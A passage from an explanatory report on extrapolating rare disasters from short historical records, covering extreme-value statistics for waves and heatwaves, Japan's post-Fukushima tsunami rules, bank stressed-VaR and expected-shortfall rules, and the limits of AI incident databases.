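In an ordinary year the three coasts look the same. The 50-year wave is 3.3 m on the second coast and 5.4 m on the third, a difference that a fifty-year record might not reveal. The 1,000-year waves differ so much that a seawall could protect a site on the second coast, while a site on the third would have to be abandoned.

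An engineer therefore has to know ξ, and few records are long enough to estimate it precisely. With fifty annual maxima, its standard error is around 0.1 even if the theory fits perfectly, so an estimate of 0.15 would be compatible with a true value of either 0 or 0.3. The best estimate of the 1,000-year wave would be 8.3 m, but any height from 5 to 15 m would be hard to rule out.

The 8.3 m figure, which many engineers would report on its own, understates the danger. Suppose the three values 0, 0.15 and 0.3 are equally likely. The chance of a wave above 8.3 m in any year is then the average of about 1 in 180,000, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 170. That average is about 1 in 430, and most of it comes from the worst case. *A Fully Probabilistic Approach to Extreme Rainfall Modeling* makes the same argument about the rainstorm that devastated the coast of Venezuela in December 1999, concluding that methods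 that ignore uncertainty about the model and its predictions are bound to be over-optimistic.

### How far past the record?

Researchers can test these extrapolations on simulations, which can cover as many years as computing power allows. *Extreme Value Statistics of the Total Energy in an Intermediate Complexity Model* did this with a simplified model of the jet stream, whose energy has a physical ceiling, so ξ should be negative. In one bad case, 50 annual maxima gave a positive ξ, which would mean the energy has no ceiling. The paper advises that it is "not quite safe" to estimate return levels for periods longer than the record.

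Estimating real storm surges seems to take even more data than that. In *Neglecting Model Structural Uncertainty Underestimates Upper Tails of Flood Hazard* (2017), estimates of the 20-year surge stabilized only after about 60 years of data.

Planners often have to extrapolate far beyond the length of their records. *Deep uncertainties in sea-level rise and storm surge projections* (2017) uses a 137-year Dutch tide record to estimate a surge with a 10,000-year return period, 73 times the length of the record. A record that long has a 1.4% chance of containing such a surge, so nobody can use it to check the estimate.

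American dam engineers have a working rule for how far to go. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Hydrologic Hazard Analysis* (2019), a chapter of guidance on dam and levee safety, lists the rarest flood that each kind of data can credibly support:

| Data | Typical limit | Best case |
|---|---|---|
| River flow at the site | 1 in 100 a year | 1 in 200 |
| River flow across the region | 1 in 500 | 1 in 1,000 |
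| Rainfall across the region | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| River flow and ancient floods at the site | 1 in 4,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| River flow and ancient floods across the region | 1 in 15,000 | 1 in 40,000 |

Flow records at one site usually cover 50 to 100 years, so under the first row an engineer can extrapolate only to about twice that length. Engineers estimate rarer floods by adding other data, mostly from longer ago or from more places.

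Geologists extend the record backwards by looking for the deposits of ancient floods, which can be 10 to 100 times older than the gauge, just as the sand under the Sendai plain was far older than any tide gauge in Japan. Old newspapers can also help. The USGS, America's geological survey, gives the example of a report that the flood of 1880 was the largest since 1869, which puts a limit on every flood in between. Even a few extra years of records can matter. The wettest month at Oxford's Radcliffe Observatory since 1767 is September 1774, with about 15% more rain than any other, according to Kelder, Heinrich and colleagues (2025) in *How to stop being surprised by unprecedented weather*. A record that began in 1775 would contain nothing like it in 250 years. Kelder and colleagues add that old measurements are less certain, which can make the distant past look more extreme than it was.

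### Heatwaves that the formula called impossible

During a heatwave on the Pacific coast of North America in June 2021, Lytton, British Columbia, reached 49.6 °C, 5.2 °C above the previous record in observations going back to 1917. Extreme value fits to the data up to 2020 gave a negative shape parameter ξ, as fits to temperature usually do, which implies an upper limit. The heatwave exceeded that limit. *The Effect of a Short Observational Record* (Zeder, 2023) tested the standard method on climate simulations and artificial data, and found that it generally underestimates high return levels when records are short.

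After the heat wave, some people defended the statistical approach by changing the fit. *When record breaking heat waves should not surprise* fits a heavy-tailed distribution to temperatures in Portland, Oregon, and estimates a return period of 300 to 1,000 years for an event that others had called "virtually impossible". That estimate may be right, but a heavy tail is easier to find after the event, and Zeder also found that an analysis prompted by an extreme event is biased, in a way that depends on whether the analyst includes the event in the fit.

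In *Data-driven upper bounds and event attribution for unprecedented heatwaves*, Risser (2024) removed about 1,500 of the most exceptional yearly maximum temperatures from the records of 7,992 weather stations between 1901 and 2022, fitted generalized extreme value distributions to the rest, and checked whether the removed temperatures fell below the estimated ceilings. When each station was fitted separately, only 16.2% of the removed temperatures were very likely to be below the ceiling. When the model pooled information from neighbouring stations and allowed for one heatwave hitting many stations at once, the figure was 85.7%.

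The shared model also did best on a score that penalises spreading probability too widely, so its success on this test does not seem to come from setting every ceiling absurdly high. The more troubling result is that the simplest model fitted the ordinary years best and predicted the hidden extremes worst, so an analyst who chose a model by how well it matched the record would have chosen the wrong one.

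Pooling helps here because nearby stations have similar climates. Outside assumptions about the shape parameter ξ can also help. In *Accounting for Seasonality in Extreme Sea Level Estimation* (2022), which covers four British ports, adding prior information about ξ narrowed the uncertainty in the 10,000-year sea level by 2.5 m, though the narrower range is only as reliable as that information.

Physics can also provide an upper limit. For dams, engineers calculate the *probable maximum flood*, the runoff from the worst combination of weather and ground conditions they consider reasonably possible. The Bureau of Reclamation uses it as the limit when a statistical curve exceeds it, and according to the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, it has typically been the design-basis flood for nuclear plants on rivers. This limit still depends partly on the historical record. One common way of calculating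 the maximum rainfall starts from the highest humidity measured at the site over fifty years or more, and a longer record would probably contain a higher value.

### When the process changes

Longer records, pooled data and physical limits all help when the sample is too small, but they help much less when future events come from a different process than the one that produced the record.

Suppose the sea at the invented coast rises by half a metre. With ξ at zero, every high level becomes 2.3 times as frequent, and the 1,000-year wave becomes a 435-year wave. A longer record makes the estimate worse unless it is corrected for the rise, because most of the extra years date from when the sea was lower. The remedy is to understand the cause of the change and include it in the model, as Risser did with greenhouse gases. Risser found that 21 of the recorded heatwaves would have been impossible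 without climate change.

This works for sea level because people know what is changing and measure it. It doesn't work when nobody knows a change is coming, as when calm markets turned turbulent in 2007. Changes are also hard to detect from the extremes themselves. *Estimating changes in temperature extremes from millennial scale climate simulations* (2015) compares estimates from short pieces of very long simulations with the true values. With 20-year pieces, the errors were about as large as the changes themselves.

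Fitting one distribution across several regimes gives an average that may describe none of them. *Extremes of solar spectral irradiance in the SORCE/XPS record* (2026) raises this problem about its own 15-year record, which spans different phases of solar activity, and recommends treating the longest return levels as scenarios.

### When the record comes from the wrong population

Floods on the American Gulf and Atlantic coasts come from both ordinary and tropical storms, and the two kinds of flood have different tails. If a tropical storm reaches a given river once in forty years on average, a thirty-year record has a 47% chance of containing only ordinary floods. An extreme value distribution fitted to that record may match it closely and have a well-estimated ξ, but it won't describe the tropical floods that could destroy the town. The Bureau of Reclamation tells engineers to estimate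 a separate curve for each kind of storm and then combine them.

Pooling records from several places is the best remedy here, since a neighbouring river may have had the tropical storm, but it also has the most ways to go wrong. Ten gauges with fifty years each don't amount to 500 years of data if the same storms hit all of them. Someone also has to decide which places are alike. Kagan and Jackson's argument about Tohoku depended on treating the world's subduction zones as alike. A statistician can test whether zones differ, but with so few giant earthquakes the test will rarely be conclusive.

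No amount of extra data helps if the borrowed population is the wrong one altogether, as corporate bonds were for UBS's mortgage securities.

### When only survivors keep records

The calculations so far assume that someone would survive to record the event. If the event destroys whoever keeps the record, every surviving record is blank. Because of this *observation selection effect*, the chance of a blank record, given that somebody is reading it, is 1 instead of (1 − 1/T)^n, whatever T is, and the rule of three no longer gives an upper bound on the event's probability. A bank therefore cannot infer how common fatal losses are from the fact that it has never suffered one.

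For banks the remedy is easy, because other people kept records of the banks that failed, and these can be pooled with the records of the survivors. For events that could end humanity there is no such pool, at least on Earth. *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* makes the point that, for cosmic disasters such as a collapse of the vacuum, every observer must find that our species has survived this long, however dangerous the universe is.

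Partial destruction produces a partial bias, as in the toy model of *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007). Let P be the chance that a catastrophe happened in some past period, and Q the chance that humans would exist today if it had. By Bayes' rule, the chance that people who do exist will find it in their past is

$$P' = \frac{PQ}{1 - P + PQ}$$

If P is 50% and Q is 10%, then P′ is 9%, and people who take their history at face value would underestimate the risk by a factor of more than five. If Q is 0.1%, the factor is 500. The paper calls this factor the *anthropic overconfidence parameter*. The bias disappears when Q is 1, so it doesn't matter for tsunamis or market crashes, which leave plenty of witnesses.

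Not everyone accepts that the correction is so simple. *How to Select Observers* (2020) argues that such effects can change completely with the assumptions about how the observer was selected, so anyone who invokes them should state those assumptions. This disagreement is hard to settle by observation, but it does not restore the value of the blank record. It concerns how to reason from our own existence, and evidence that did not depend on our survival is a better source. The Moon's craters, for example, would be there whether or not we had survived. For a new danger, there may be no such evidence.

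### When the record is enough

For many purposes a record is enough. A fifty-year record has a 99.5% chance of containing at least one 10-year flood, and on average it contains five. A town that wants to know how often its riverside car park will flood can count past floods, provided the process is fairly stable and future floods come from the same kinds of storm. It doesn't need extreme value theory, and an error in ξ would hardly matter.

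A record with no events can also settle a question if the stakes are modest and the period is short. If a site has gone 400 years without a flood, the chance of one there in the next ten years is at most about 7%, at 95% confidence. That is low enough for a farmer deciding where to put a shed, but not for a nuclear plant.

Sometimes the decision doesn't depend on the probability. If a dam can safely pass its probable maximum flood, the Bureau of Reclamation's engineers typically stop studying whether floods could overtop it, though they are still supposed to ask whether a spillway gate might jam. They don't assign that flood a return period.

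## What replaced the historical record in nuclear and banking rules, and has it held?

Both fields still use historical data, but they changed how they use it. Japan's nuclear regulator stopped letting the history of one stretch of coast limit the earthquake that a plant must withstand, and bank regulators made banks add a crisis year to the recent years in their calculations. No tsunami like that of 2011 has tested the new nuclear rules. Markets tested the banking rules in 2020, 2022 and 2023. The crisis year was a fair guide to the share-price falls of 2020 but a poor one to the bond-market shocks that followed.

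### A standard tsunami with no local ceiling

In June 2013 the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), which had replaced NISA, adopted a review guide for checking each plant's *standard tsunami*, the new name for the design-basis wave. Parts of the guide can be read as responses to TEPCO's reasons for waiting. TEPCO had no record of a large earthquake off Fukushima, but under the guide examiners cannot rule out a giant earthquake anywhere on a subduction boundary, even where none has happened, and must not treat the largest past event as a limit. TEPCO had also found no Jogan deposits in the south of the prefecture. Examiners must now consider that a survey can miss deposits, and that a tsunami reaches higher and further inland than the sand it leaves.

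To set the design tsunami, a company's engineers assume an earthquake that breaks the plate boundary from the deep end of the earthquake zone up to the trench. They join neighbouring segments and calculate the magnitude from the total area. They put the largest slip near the trench, as in the 2011 earthquake. Then they vary the details and keep the worst result for the plant, as under the 2002 method.

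The guide's reference magnitudes are 9.6 for the Kurile and Japan Trenches together, 9.2 for the Izu-Ogasawara Trench further south, and 9.6 for the boundary from the Nankai Trough to the Ryukyu Islands. A magnitude 9.6 earthquake has 32 times the seismic moment of the largest earthquake on the civil engineers' 2002 list for the Japan Trench.

The historical record now mainly sets a minimum. According to an English outline of the Nuclear Regulation Authority's rules, the standard tsunami must run up higher than any that geologists and historians infer from deposits and records. The 2002 method had a similar check, but its users also took their largest earthquake from the same records. A company must also examine any estimate that another government body has made for the area and adopt whatever parts are needed to be on the safe side. That rule would have made it harder for TEPCO to put aside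 the Headquarters' 2002 conclusion.

The resulting heights differ widely between sites. At Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, on the Sea of Japan, TEPCO allowed for linked faults and undersea landslides and arrived at 6.8 m at the water intake and 7.6 m on land. At Onagawa, Tohoku Electric raised its figure from 13.6 m to 23.1 m.

The new magnitudes still depend on the historical record. The guide's maximum is only slightly higher than the magnitude of the 1960 Chilean earthquake, and the pattern of slip comes largely from studies of the 2011 earthquake. Japan's regulator has in effect accepted Kagan and Jackson's argument that all subduction zones belong in one catalogue. That catalogue is far richer than 325 years of records from one coast, but it still contains only about a century of measurements.

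### What the civil engineers admitted

The Japan Society of Civil Engineers replaced its 2002 method in *Tsunami Assessment Method for Nuclear Power Plants in Japan 2016* (2016). In the preface, committee chair Kyuichi Maruyama acknowledged criticism of the society over TEPCO's use of the 2002 method at Fukushima Daiichi. He wrote that in 2002 "the largest ever recorded tsunami was used as the benchmark", on the assumption that people would add new knowledge as it came.

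This is candid about the record but a little less candid about responsibility. The society expected others to add new knowledge to its method. When TEPCO's engineers had new knowledge in 2008, their managers sent it to the society and waited, so the society and TEPCO could each believe that the other was keeping the estimate up to date.

The society concluded from 2011 that the design height was too low and that the plant was badly prepared for anything higher. The 2016 method addresses the height by letting engineers vary the slip from one part of a fault to another, consider several source areas breaking at once, and include landslides and volcanic collapses. But it leaves much to their judgement. The society describes its examples as neither a universal maximum nor a required minimum, and engineers still place each source where it seems reasonable given past earthquakes and other knowledge.

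### Adding up the chances of a flood

The society also recommends *probabilistic tsunami hazard analysis*, which estimates the chance per year that the sea will exceed each height. The *deterministic* method described so far gives the height of the worst wave from a chosen set of earthquakes. The society compiled its version of the probabilistic method in 2009 but did not publish it, as *Methods of Probabilistic Tsunami Hazard Analysis* (2011), until six months after the disaster, with a warning that it did not yet reflect the earthquake of that March.

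An engineer goes through five steps:

1. List every source that could send a significant wave to the plant.
2. Give each source a range of magnitudes and a yearly rate for each.
3. Simulate the wave from each earthquake, and allow for scatter, because real waves differ from calculated ones.
4. For a given height, multiply each earthquake's rate by the chance that its wave exceeds that height, and add up the products.
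5. Repeat the calculation for each rival model that experts take seriously, give each model a weight, and average the results.

In symbols, if earthquake i happens at rate ν_i and its simulated wave is H_i, the rate of waves above h is

$$\lambda(h) = \sum_i \nu_i \left[1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{\ln(h/H_i)}{\beta}\right)\right]$$

Here Φ is the cumulative bell curve and β is the scatter. The formula assumes that the logarithms of the errors follow a bell curve. With the largest scatter the society accepted in 2002, β is the natural logarithm of 1.45, or 0.37.

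The table shows this calculation for a hypothetical plant with three sources. The last two columns give the expected number of waves above 10 m and above 15 m in 100,000 years.

| Source | Average interval (years) | Simulated wave (m) | Above 10 m | Above 15 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude 8.0, well documented | 100 | 4 | 7 | 0.2 |
| Magnitude 8.5, known from deposits | 500 | 8 | 55 | 9 |
| Magnitude 9.0, disputed | 1,000 | 13 | 76 | 35 |
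| All three | | | 138 | 44 |

If all three sources are real, the sea exceeds 10 m about once in 730 years. Without the disputed magnitude 9 source, it does so about once in 1,600 years. Engineers represent such disagreements in a *logic tree*, in which each branch is one version of the facts and has a weight. If half the experts believe in the magnitude 9 source and its branch gets a weight of 50%, the average rate is once in 1,000 years, or a 4% chance that the sea exceeds 10 m during forty years of operation.

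The logic tree improves on the 2008 approach, when TEPCO's managers had to treat the earthquake source off Fukushima as either in the design or out of it, and left it out while they waited. In a logic tree, a disputed earthquake adds to the estimated hazard as soon as it is given a weight. Even a 10% weight in the example would add about eight waves above 10 m per 100,000 years.

But someone has to choose how much weight to give the disputed source, and a rate of once in 1,000 years can't be checked against any catalogue. For waves above 15 m, the estimated rate varies almost fivefold with that weight. Engineers used to have discretion over which historical earthquakes to count, and now they have it over models and weights. Japan's guide limits this discretion by requiring companies to consult experts with different views and to state which of three levels of consultation they used.

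Japanese examiners also treat the probability as secondary. The company sets the standard tsunami deterministically, then looks up how likely a higher wave is. According to the NRA's outline, this should make designers recognise that a higher wave is possible and keep reducing the "residual risk". The NRA's rules on the standard tsunami set no maximum for that probability.

### Planning for a wave over the wall

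The second lesson, preparing for a wave above the design basis, may matter more than any change in the design height, because a plant can still avoid an accident if the height is wrong but it can cope with flooding. After the disaster, the Japan Society of Civil Engineers proposed calling this ability "anti-catastrophe" to distinguish it from ordinary safety. The idea applies the older principle of *defence in depth*, which gives a plant several independent layers of protection.

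Under the 2013 rules, a company must keep the standard tsunami off the site, limit any leaks, and seal the rooms that contain the most important equipment behind watertight barriers. The regulator wants the sealed rooms partly in case a wave comes over the seawall. At the Tokai plant, north-east of Tokyo, it asked the operator to consider a tsunami that knocks out the plant's final cooling as a separate accident, according to the Japan Atomic Industrial Forum. The law now also lets the regulator apply new knowledge to existing plants, whereas its predecessor, NISA, had only asked companies to recheck theirs.

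International guidance has moved the same way. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) published its main safety guide on floods in 2011, after the 2004 tsunami affected a nuclear site at Kalpakkam in India. The guide's detailed supplement, *Tsunami and Seiche Hazards in Site Evaluation for Nuclear Installations* (2025), covers both kinds of calculation and notes that records of extreme tsunamis are very sparse or do not exist. It presents its recommendations as expert opinion rather than the consensus of member states.

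The nearest thing to a test came on 1 January 2024, when a large earthquake struck the Noto Peninsula, close to the Shika plant on the Sea of Japan. The tsunami there was only about 3 m high, and the reactors had been shut since 2011. The length of the rupture was more worrying. The operator, Hokuriku Electric, had joined fault segments in its application, as the rule requires, but it assumed that only 96 km of linked faults might break, and about 150 km did.

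### Nineteen waves chosen to fit

At the Hamaoka plant in central Japan, the problem was dishonesty. The case concerns earthquake shaking, but engineers use a similar mixture of models and judgement for tsunamis. Hamaoka lies where seismologists expect a great Nankai Trough earthquake. Its owner, Chubu Electric, applied in 2014 and 2015 to restart two reactors. The regulator broadly approved the plant's design ground motion in September 2023 and its design tsunami in October 2024, according to The Japan News' *Hamaoka Nuclear Plant Restart Likely Delayed by Improper Earthquake Data* (2026).

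Chubu employees picked the simulated seismic wave they wanted and then chose 19 others that made it look average, according to Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026). The company had told examiners that it generated 20 sets of waves and used the one closest to the average. Suppose a model produces peak shaking anywhere between 800 and 1,600 units and the company wants 1,000. It only has to run the model many times, pick a result of 1,000, and keep 19 others spread evenly around it. Each of the 20 waves is a genuine output of an accepted model, so an examiner who checked them one by one would find nothing wrong.

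A committee of outside lawyers found improper practices in at least 208 of 225 suspect assessments. The falsification began by about 2012, and senior managers dismissed internal warnings in 2019 and 2021 (World Nuclear News, *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units*, 2026). The regulator learned of it only through a whistleblower in February 2025 (The Japan News, *Japan’s Hamaoka Nuclear Plant May See New Screenings amid Data Fraud Scandal*, 2026). Chubu announced in September 2026 that it would withdraw its restart applications, and its president and chairman resigned. In November it announced action against seven former executives (*Chubu Electric Submits Improvement Plan over Hamaoka Scandal*, 2026).

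The fraud started before the 2013 rules, so the rules did not cause it, but expert examiners working under them missed it for years. A company can rerun a simulation until it gets a result it likes, which it cannot do with a historical event such as the 1896 tsunami. If regulators rely more on models, they need to see every run, including the ones the company discarded.

### A year of crisis, added to VaR

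Bank regulators acted sooner. In July 2009 the Basel Committee (it has changed its spelling since 1996) told banks to calculate a second VaR, called *stressed VaR*. The bank takes today's portfolio, as before, but applies the price moves of a continuous twelve-month period of severe losses. The Committee suggested that a period in 2007 and 2008 would suit many portfolios. Capital for market risk became, apart from some additional charges,

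$$\text{capital} = \max(\text{VaR}_{t-1},\, m_c\,\overline{\text{VaR}}) + \max(\text{sVaR}_{t-1},\, m_s\,\overline{\text{sVaR}})$$

The bars mark sixty-day averages, as in the 1996 rule, and each multiplier m is at least 3. If the trader in the earlier example, whose ten-day VaR was $6.6 million, had a stressed VaR of $20 million, the charge would rise from about $20 million to about $80 million.

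The main benefit is that the figure no longer falls when a crisis drops out of the data window. It stays high through the calm years, when banks take on the positions that later lose them money.

A longer historical record would not have helped with UBS's super senior CDOs, so the Committee dealt with them separately, by adding charges on securitised debt that were not based on the bank's own model.

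### The average of the worst days

Stressed VaR still ignored how bad the losses beyond the cut-off were. In 2016 the Committee decided to replace both VaRs, for the purpose of setting capital, with *expected shortfall*, the average loss in the worst cases. At the 97.5% level, which it chose, this is

$$\text{ES} = \frac{1}{0.025}\int_{0.975}^{1}\text{VaR}_u\,du$$

With 250 days of results, expected shortfall is roughly the average of the six worst. The trader's five worst losses were $2.7, $2.4, $2.1, $1.9 and $1.7 million. If the sixth was $1.6 million, the average is about $2.1 million, the same as the 99% VaR. Under the bell curve the two measures are almost identical, at 2.34 and 2.33 standard deviations. The Committee did not intend to raise the figure for ordinary portfolios.

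VaR and expected shortfall diverge when the worst losses are very large. If the worst day's loss were $20 million instead of $2.7 million, the third-worst loss would not change, so VaR would stay at $2.1 million, but expected shortfall would rise to about $5 million. A trader who earns a small steady income by insuring others against disaster can look safe under VaR if disasters happen less often than one day in a hundred. The same trader looks less safe under expected shortfall once the data include a disaster.

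Expected shortfall calculated from historical losses is an average of some of those losses, so it cannot exceed the worst of them. The Basel Committee therefore kept a stress period, requiring banks to search back at least to 2007 for the twelve months that would be worst for their current portfolio. It also lengthened the assumed time needed to sell, from ten days to as many as 120 for the least liquid risks.

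Two further changes would have stopped UBS from borrowing the history of corporate bonds. A bank may include a risk in its model only if it can show enough real prices for it, for example 100 over the past year. Otherwise it must set aside capital for that risk under a separate stress scenario. Banks also may no longer use their own models for securitised debt in the trading book. These changes seem a better reform than the change of formula, because a missing history now costs the bank money, whereas it used to hide the risk.

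Adoption has been slow. Canada, Japan and Switzerland have brought in the new system. In 2025 the European Commission postponed it again, to January 2027. Britain's regulator planned to start most of its version on the same date and the part for banks' own models in January 2028. American regulators proposed it in July 2023, met strong opposition from banks, and had not adopted a final rule by the end of 2025. A decade after the Committee's decision, banks in the EU, Britain and the United States that used their own models still based their capital requirements on VaR plus stressed VaR.

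### Scenarios, forwards and backwards

Supervisors also began to run stress tests themselves instead of leaving them to banks like UBS. In early 2009 American officials tested 19 large banks against a deep recession and found that ten of them needed about $75 billion more capital in total. They published each bank's results, which helped to restore confidence.

European tests were less convincing. Ireland's two largest banks passed in July 2010 and needed rescuing within months. The Belgian-French bank Dexia passed in July 2011 and broke up that October. The officials who chose the scenarios did not want to assume that a eurozone government might default, probably because they worried that doing so would cause alarm.

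A *reverse stress test* removes some of this temptation. Managers begin with the bank's failure and work backwards to the events that would cause it. British regulators made it compulsory from late 2010. Managers cannot make the scenario too mild, because it must destroy the bank, but they can still dismiss the result as implausible. At TEPCO, the same exercise would have started with water over the 10 m ground and the loss of every generator in the basements. The engineers could then have asked what it would cost to prevent that before anyone argued about the source of the wave.

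### March 2020

When the pandemic reached financial markets, many large banks had several VaR exceptions within weeks because their one-year data windows mostly covered the calm markets of 2019. As in 2007, the exceptions came in clusters and the VaR figures lagged behind the rise in risk.

Stressed VaR did better in March 2020. The capital rules use ten-day losses, and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, lost about 23% in the worst ten trading days of that month, close to the roughly 26% it lost in the worst ten of October 2008. Its one-day fall of 12% on 16 March was larger than any in 2008. No large bank failed, but it is hard to tell how much the capital rules helped, because central banks bought bonds on a huge scale and governments supported borrowers.

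Supervisors then softened the penalty for exceptions. In 2020 the European Central Bank and the British regulator offset the rise in the capital multiplier, and a change in EU law let supervisors disregard exceptions that did not come from flaws in the model. This was sensible, because banks that need more capital in the middle of a panic may sell assets and make it worse. But the main check on VaR was therefore weakest when it found the most errors. The stressed figure does not need this relief, because it is already high before a crisis begins.

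Counting exceptions also missed some large losses. In March 2021 Credit Suisse lost about $5.5 billion when Archegos, an investment firm that had borrowed to buy shares, could not pay. VaR measured the risk in the bank's own trading, so it did not cover losses from lending to a client whose investments lost money.

### Gilts in 2022

The next shock came in British government bonds, or gilts, after the government announced large unfunded tax cuts on 23 September 2022. Gilt prices fell so fast that the Bank of England stepped in five days later to buy them. Jon Cunliffe, then a deputy governor, told a parliamentary committee that the four-day rise in yields on 30-year gilts was more than twice the largest in the Bank's data, which went back to 2000. A stress year taken from 2008 would have been of little use, because 2008 was a milder year for long gilts than 2022.

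The trouble centred on pension funds that had borrowed to buy gilts. Suppose a fund puts up £100 million, borrows £200 million and buys £300 million of long gilts. If yields rise by one percentage point, the gilts lose about a fifth of their value, or £60 million. A rise of about 1.7 points wipes out the fund's own money. Its lenders demand cash before then, so it has to sell gilts, which pushes yields up further. Most schemes remained solvent because higher yields also reduced the present value of the pensions they owed, but they were short of cash for a few days, which was enough to threaten the market.

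The episode shows that 22 years of data were a poor guide to the worst four days, but not that stressed VaR failed, because pension funds are not subject to bank capital rules. The Bank later recommended that such funds be able to survive a rise of at least 2.5 points, roughly twice the rise in September 2022. That leaves a margin above the new record, a step few planners in these cases had thought to take.

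### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, a lender to American technology companies, failed on 10 March 2023. At the end of 2022 it held about $120 billion of bonds, most of them safe government and mortgage securities bought when interest rates were near zero, and about $16 billion of shareholders' capital. After those purchases, the Federal Reserve raised its rate by 4.5 percentage points in under a year, and the bonds lost more than $17 billion in value. On 8 March the bank sold some of them at a loss. Depositors withdrew $42 billion the next day.

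Neither VaR nor stressed VaR applied to Silicon Valley Bank's bonds, because the rules cover what a bank trades and the bank held these bonds as long-term investments. Interest-rate tests should have caught the problem. But the Federal Reserve's severe scenario for 2022, like those of most years, combined a deep recession with low interest rates, as in recent American recessions. Falling rates raise the value of bonds, so the test would have made the bank's bonds look safer than they were. The bank would not have faced the test until 2024 anyway, because it had only recently become one of the largest banks.

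International regulators overlooked the same risk. The Basel Committee's 2016 standard for interest-rate risk used a shock of two percentage points for the dollar, calibrated on data from 2000 to 2015, when rates mostly fell. In 2024 the committee extended the data to 2023 and made the method stricter.

American supervisors had looked beyond that record, however, and in 2010 had advised banks to test interest rate rises of three and four percentage points. The bank's own tests showed a breach of its limits, and in 2022 its managers changed their assumption about how long depositors would stay, which reduced the measured risk. The Federal Reserve's review, published in April 2023, criticised the managers for this and its own supervisors for acting too slowly. Like Chubu's employees, the managers changed the model when they disliked its result, though they did not forge data.

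A reverse stress test would have been simple. A one-point rise in rates cuts the value of such bonds by about 5 or 6%, which here was some $6.6 billion, so a rise of about two and a half points would produce a loss of $16 billion. The managers would then have had to ask whether rates could rise that much from near zero, which had happened several times in living memory, and whether depositors might leave if that happened.

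### Has the anchor only moved to 2008?

To a large extent it has. Regulators had just lived through 2008 when they required banks to search for a crisis year at least as far back as 2007. A bank that uses this minimum never has to consider the bond-market crash of 1994 or the rate rises of around 1980. On 13 March 2023, after Silicon Valley Bank failed, the yield on two-year American government bonds fell by about 0.6 percentage points, its largest one-day fall since the 1980s. A trader who had bet on rising rates would have found no fall that large in the crisis year.

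Even so, it is a better anchor than the one it replaced. March 2020 suggests that a bank that has to hold capital against a repeat of 2008 is far better prepared for any general panic than one whose capital reflects only 2006. Each new crisis also adds a candidate year, so a bank with many gilts may now find that 2022 produces its largest losses. But a year is added only after the losses have happened, so banks will be slow to prepare for a kind of loss that has not occurred since 2007. The Lucretius problem therefore remains, although the rules now draw on a longer record.

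Japan's tsunami rules have moved further away from the historical record than banking rules have. Engineers can measure a plate boundary and use physics to work out what would happen if all of it broke, but there is no similar way to calculate a market's largest possible fall.

### What caution costs

The new requirements are expensive. Tohoku Electric built a seawall that rises 29 m above sea level at Onagawa before restarting a reactor there in 2024. In 2019 the Basel Committee estimated that its final market-risk rules would raise capital requirements for trading by about 22% on average, compared with 40% under the 2016 version. American regulators expected their broader 2023 proposal to raise the largest banks' capital requirements by about 16%, but offered to cut the increase substantially after the banks protested.

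Some of the banks' complaints are fair. Adding VaR to stressed VaR counts much of the same risk twice, which expected shortfall would correct if regulators adopted it. Higher capital charges may also push trading towards hedge funds, which hold no such capital. The claim that the rules are simply too conservative is harder to accept after 2023, when a bank failed because it had bought too many government bonds, which the rules treat as nearly free of credit risk. If the charge is too high on one asset and too low on another, a bank may buy more of the second.

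Engineers can use the probabilistic method to judge how much caution is enough when designing a seawall. If another 5 m of wall would reduce the chance of flooding from once in 10,000 years to once in 20,000, the money might be better spent on sealed rooms and spare generators. The weights in the logic tree are uncertain, but engineers can compare the two options under several sets of weights to see whether the better choice changes.

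American banks have also attacked the stress tests as arbitrary and secretive, and their trade associations sued the Federal Reserve over them in December 2024. In 2025 the Fed proposed to publish its models and consult on each scenario in advance. This would make the process fairer and the requirements more predictable, but banks could choose holdings that do well in a scenario they had already seen. The test would then be a poorer measure of how they would fare in other shocks.

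## Has AI caused losses that an estimate could be anchored to?

AI has caused thousands of recorded harms, and people reportedly lost their savings or their lives in some of them. None is clearly a catastrophe of the kind that regulators and insurers want to estimate. An analyst could try to extrapolate from incident databases, insurance claims, or investigations of a few serious breaches in 2026. The databases are large but don't measure how often harm happens, and there are hardly any claims. The breaches are at best precursors, smaller failures that share some of their causes with a possible catastrophe.

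### What incident databases count

The AI Incident Database, which collects reports from the public and from specialists, recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The OECD's monitor, which is built from news articles, reached 435 incidents in one month at the start of 2026, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*. One reason its count is higher is that it includes hazards as well as incidents. Its entries for September 2026 include a study of AI agents in a simulated environment and a warning from China's spy chief, neither of which was a loss.

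The rise from 233 to 362 could mean that AI did more harm, that more people used it, or that more people reported it. Our World in Data (2026) warns that the AI Incident Database probably undercounts, especially where there is little media coverage, and that the totals for past years keep changing. MIT AI Risk Repository's *Incident Timeline* notes that reporting is voluntary, and the project uses a language model to classify the reports. About half of the reported incidents now involve generated video, voice or images, according to MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*. Journalists can easily find and show fake videos, which may account for part of that share.

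The database's editors added 148 incidents between May and July 2026, and 15 of them concern Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. One editor, Atherton, had noticed reports of AI-generated videos around an election there and searched back through the local press. In *AI Incident Roundup*, Atherton (2026) warns against treating such clusters as measures of how often harm occurs. The same batch has 27 cases of scams and impersonation but only 11 that involve AI agents or AI-assisted hacking, the group closest to the catastrophes that worry researchers.

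The entries are even less useful for estimating severity. Few of their titles give a sum of money, and the sums range from about $2,000, lost to a voice-cloning scam in India, to $75 million in proceeds for scam networks that reportedly used an AI-powered platform. Nobody knows how much of the $75 million the networks would have made without the platform.

AI's contribution is hardest to determine in some of the deadliest cases. One entry covers Google's earthquake alerts for phones, which reportedly underestimated the February 2023 Kahramanmaraş earthquake in Turkey and failed to send urgent warnings to millions of people. More than 50,000 people died, and nobody can say how many a better alert would have saved. Another entry covers a deadly American strike on an Iranian primary school in February 2026, in which an AI-enabled targeting system reportedly played a part. *Open Problems in AI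 Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) reports that experts at a workshop raised the same difficulty about cyberattacks. Public lists of software vulnerabilities typically leave out AI's contribution, even when other sources confirm it.

### What insurers have to go on

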